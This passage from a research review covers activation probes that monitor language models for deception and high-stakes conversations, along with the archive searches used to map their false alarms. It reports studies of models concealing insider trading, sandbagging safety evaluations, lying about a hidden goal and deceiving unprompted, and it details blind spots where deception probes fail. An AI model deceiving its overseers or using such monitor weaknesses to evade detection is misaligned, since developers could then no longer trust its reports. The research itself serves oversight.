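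For comparison, the researchers drew the same number of queries from the model without any search. Two queries for the same question followed different strategies 66% of the time in the archive and 46% in the plain sample. They then trained one model with the archive as extra material and another with the plain sample. In 128 attempts per question, the first model produced 9.1 different correct strategies on average and the second produced 7.4. Both solved about three quarters of the questions at least once.

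Here the archive's variety improved training, though it had not for the reward model. This is probably because these questions had many valid strategies to preserve, whereas the reward model's training errors were all of one kind. Moussa and colleagues also counted strategies with a separate program that did not use the search's own labels, so the archive had no built-in advantage.

In this comparison, the search specified which approach the model should try next, and plain sampling did not. Some or all of the benefit may therefore come from requesting particular approaches rather than from storing elites and altering them. A researcher could separate these effects by asking the model for every approach in turn, with the same number of attempts and no earlier query to work from. Mapping a language-model feature would need the same control.

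## Probes for deception and high-stakes conversations

In the previous section, a program could check the final answer of every edited solution, but it can't check in the same way whether a reply is deceptive. A high score from a deception probe counts as a false alarm only once someone has established that the reply is honest. Mapping a probe's false alarms therefore requires both a search for high-scoring replies and a way to judge whether those replies are honest, and that judgment can be wrong.

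### From activations to an alarm

To train a linear probe, researchers collect texts with and without a concept, run the language model on them, and record the activations h(x) at one layer, often averaged over the tokens. Logistic regression then looks for weights w and a constant b that bring

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h(x) + b)))

close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for the rest. A simpler method is to average the activations of each group and use the difference between the two averages as the direction w. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a probe this way to tell whether a prompt looks like a test of the model or like ordinary use.

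To use the probe as an alarm, a researcher has to choose a threshold. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, they can score 1,000 harmless conversations and set the threshold so that ten exceed it. That rate applies only to conversations similar to those 1,000.

Papers usually report a probe's AUC, the measure PRISM used for its labels, which here compares texts with the concept to texts without it. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can be high even if the probe misses most cases at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979, but it detected only 57% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 19% at a rate of 1%.

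Logistic regression will use any difference between the two groups of texts, whether or not the researchers intended it. If most of the deceptive examples were also fiction, the probe would probably also activate on honest fiction.

### A deception probe trained on instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a probe for strategic deception in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data as pairs of conversations with the same reply, such as a statement about blue whales. One conversation includes an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and the other an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. Training leaves out the last five tokens of each reply, which often determine whether the statement is true. The probe therefore learns to distinguish the two instructions rather than lies from honest statements.

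The probe still worked well on some realistic tests, with an AUC above 0.96 on test sets that included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. But later studies found that such probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues retrained the probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. Its AUC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. A value below 0.5 means honest replies tended to score as more deceptive than lies. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. The probe flagged as deceptive its truthful answer about what Boeing had known of the 737 MAX's software problems. The researchers suggest that the probe may score honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about outright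 lies scored that answer as honest.

The choice of instructions explained 71% of the differences in performance among 2,000 probes, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. Different instructions also worked best on different datasets. The best single probe had a mean AUC of 0.721, and picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the mean to 0.797. Some of that gain is luck, but the gain suggests that "deception" covers several kinds of behaviour that one direction does not capture equally well.

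Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) retested published probes on Llama 3.3 70B in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* and found that high average scores can coexist with systematic errors. They had the model answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUC of 0.862. When both answers followed the same flat-earther instruction, the AUC fell to 0.438. Much of the original separation had therefore come from the instruction.

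Another test included a request for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the false answer, "[11]", followed it. On questions like this, the probe scored the false answer as more honest in 83% of pairs. It seems to respond partly to disobedience. One reason could be the training data, where a true statement obeys an instruction to be honest and disobeys an instruction to deceive. Leaving out the last five tokens should weaken that cue but may not remove it.

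Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included orders to answer incorrectly, so that obeying no longer always meant telling the truth. It scored 0.976 on the test with a shared instruction. However, on Gemma 4, an older probe scored 0.171 with a shared instruction, even though it had passed all three of their tests for suspected confusions almost perfectly. Testing only for suspected confusions can miss the one that matters, which is a reason to use a more open-ended search for errors.

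### A probe for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. They used GPT-4o to generate pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and messages that a person in each might send. This gave about 8,000 training texts in four languages and several tones. They removed ambiguous texts and those with the most obvious giveaway words, such as "minor", but a classifier that only counted words could still label 89% of the training texts correctly.

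Their main probe doesn't weight all tokens equally. If aₛ is the activation at token s, the score before conversion to a probability is

Σₛ αₛ (v · aₛ), where αₛ = exp(q · aₛ) / Σⱼ exp(q · aⱼ).

Training sets both v, which measures how high-stakes a token looks, and q, which decides how much the token counts.

The six test sets included medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and attempts to get harmful answers from a chatbot. The mean AUC was 0.916, about the same as for medium-sized language models used as monitors, but probing took roughly a millionth of the computation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

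Some false alarms have an obvious trigger. The probe flagged a message from someone who had used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but no longer flagged it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Very short messages without context, such as "What's the schedule?", also caused many false alarms in the mental-health set.

The weighting can also cause misses. In one request involving a jammer, the word "jammer" looked high-stakes, but "research" and "purposes" received the largest weights, so the probe classified the request as low-stakes.

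### Very few examples, or very many

Real examples of an AI system deceiving its developers may be rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well probes work with only one to ten examples of the concept. They trained some probes to detect spam and others to detect dishonest answers. Using all the available negative examples (1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers), rather than only as many negatives as positives, raised the AUC of the five best types of probe by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty.

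The benefit did not clearly carry over to spam text messages, where the extra emails raised the AUC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points. Adding one spam email written by a language model for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty for each real one made the probes worse, possibly because they began to detect the language model's style.

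Three examples of deception may all be of one kind, and a probe can't learn the other kinds from additional examples of honest text. Those examples can reduce false alarms, but a random sample will contain few of the rare kinds of honest text that cause them. A search could find more of these. In the process-reward-model experiment, though, retraining on errors from an archive worked no better than retraining on errors from simpler searches.

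In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and assembled 163,016 training transcripts from 28 sources. They also narrowed the target from deception to statements the model believes are false.

### Where 10,000 false alarms come from

A probe with a 1% false-alarm rate raises 10,000 false alarms on a million harmless conversations. If the same traffic also includes 1,000 high-stakes conversations and the probe catches 43% of them, only 430 of the 10,430 alarms, about 4%, are correct.

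The 1% doesn't show who gets the false alarms. Here are two invented probes with the same rate:

| Kind of harmless conversation | Conversations | False alarms, probe A | False alarms, probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about fire drills and exits | 5,000 | 50 | 4,000 |
| Very short messages | 40,000 | 400 | 3,200 |
| Crime fiction | 55,000 | 550 | 1,100 |
| Everything else | 900,000 | 9,000 | 1,700 |

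Probe A's errors are scattered, so there is no single group to fix. Probe B flags 80% of the questions about fire drills and 8% of the short messages, but only about 0.2% of everything else. If retraining lowered the rate for the first two groups to 0.2%, the total number of false alarms would fall to about 2,900. The developer could then lower the threshold and catch more high-stakes conversations without exceeding 10,000.

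The difference also matters to users if an alarm blocks the conversation, because probe B would then block a school's fire-safety officer four times out of five. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter, with a larger model checking the doubtful cases, so a false alarm would only use some computing time.

Some real errors fall into recognisable groups. Nguyen and colleagues found that their probe for test-like prompts misclassified ordinary users' maths questions as tests when the questions resembled benchmark problems.

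Breaking down an average can also reveal missed cases. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.98. Most of the deceptive answers in the test came from a model instructed to deceive. In 122 of 2,928 cases, the model had deceived without such instructions, and the detector could barely tell these answers from honest ones. The AUC hardly reflects this failure, because a detector that guessed at random on those 122 answers and was perfect on the rest would also score 0.98.

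To fill in a table like the one above, a researcher needs a random sample of ordinary conversations, because an archive can't show how common the errors are. But if a kind of conversation occurs only once in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain no example of it. An archive search can generate such conversations. Its cells could combine topic and style, subject to the earlier cautions about choosing descriptors, and its score would be the probe's output. A text could enter the archive only if a judge found the concept absent, so each elite would be the strongest false alarm found in its cell. As with process reward models, a cell where the search found no false alarms could still contain some.

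For a deception probe, the search would alter the prompt and let the model write the reply. The probe would score the activations during the reply, and the judge would decide whether the reply was honest.

### Who decides that an alarm is false?

The probe can't decide this, because its output is what the researcher is testing. The judge has to use other evidence, and the search magnifies its mistakes, just as it magnifies the mistakes of a judge that sorts texts into cells. Suppose the judge labels five high-stakes medical questions harmless. A good probe gives them very high scores, so one of them probably becomes the elite, and the archive records a correct alarm as the cell's worst false alarm. If the judge instead labels the message about the emergency exit high-stakes, the search discards a false alarm, and the cell may appear to have none.

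The judge's errors also distort estimates from ordinary traffic. If the judge labels 1% of the same million harmless conversations as high-stakes, it adds 10,000 wrong labels to the 1,000 right ones. If the probe's errors are unrelated to the judge's, the probe flags about 100 of those 10,000 conversations, plus 430 of the 1,000 that really are high-stakes. It then seems to catch 530 of 11,000 high-stakes conversations, or about 5% instead of 43%.

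Errors that the judge and the probe share are harder to notice. GPT-4o labelled both the training texts and the test sets for the high-stakes probe, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. If GPT-4o overrated the stakes of every text containing "emergency", the probe might learn to do the same, and GPT-4o as judge would confirm the resulting false alarms.

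The researchers checked 20 texts from each test set by hand. Their judgements matched GPT-4o's 87% of the time and one another's 78% of the time. On the attempts to get harmful answers, which often depend on cultural knowledge, these figures fell to 75% and 58%. The researchers had already removed texts that GPT-4o found ambiguous, so agreement on ordinary conversations would probably be lower. One false alarm they list is a post whose author mentions suicidal thoughts and then describes a way of coping with them. Many people would call that post high-stakes, which would mean it was mislabelled.

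Deception is harder to judge because it depends on what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a test in which the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also narrated its character's posture and facial expression, as if writing a story, so it is unclear whether this is deception or fiction. In another example, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept insisting it was Qwen so firmly that they think the instruction may have changed its belief, in which case its answers were honest.

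Sometimes the text doesn't show whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. One had been trained to have the goal and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, which left transcripts with the same structure. A judge who read only these transcripts would have had no way to tell which model was lying, but a probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUC of 0.995.

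Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty in their training data by using falsehoods that contradict a well-known fact or something stated earlier in the conversation. They estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, taking the verdicts of another model, Claude Fable 5, as the truth. An archive could start with such cases, where the judge has evidence to check. People could also read every elite, since an archive of 200 cells holds at most 200 texts. That would expose correct alarms listed as false ones, but not false alarms that the judge had rejected, so they would also need to read a sample of the rejected texts.
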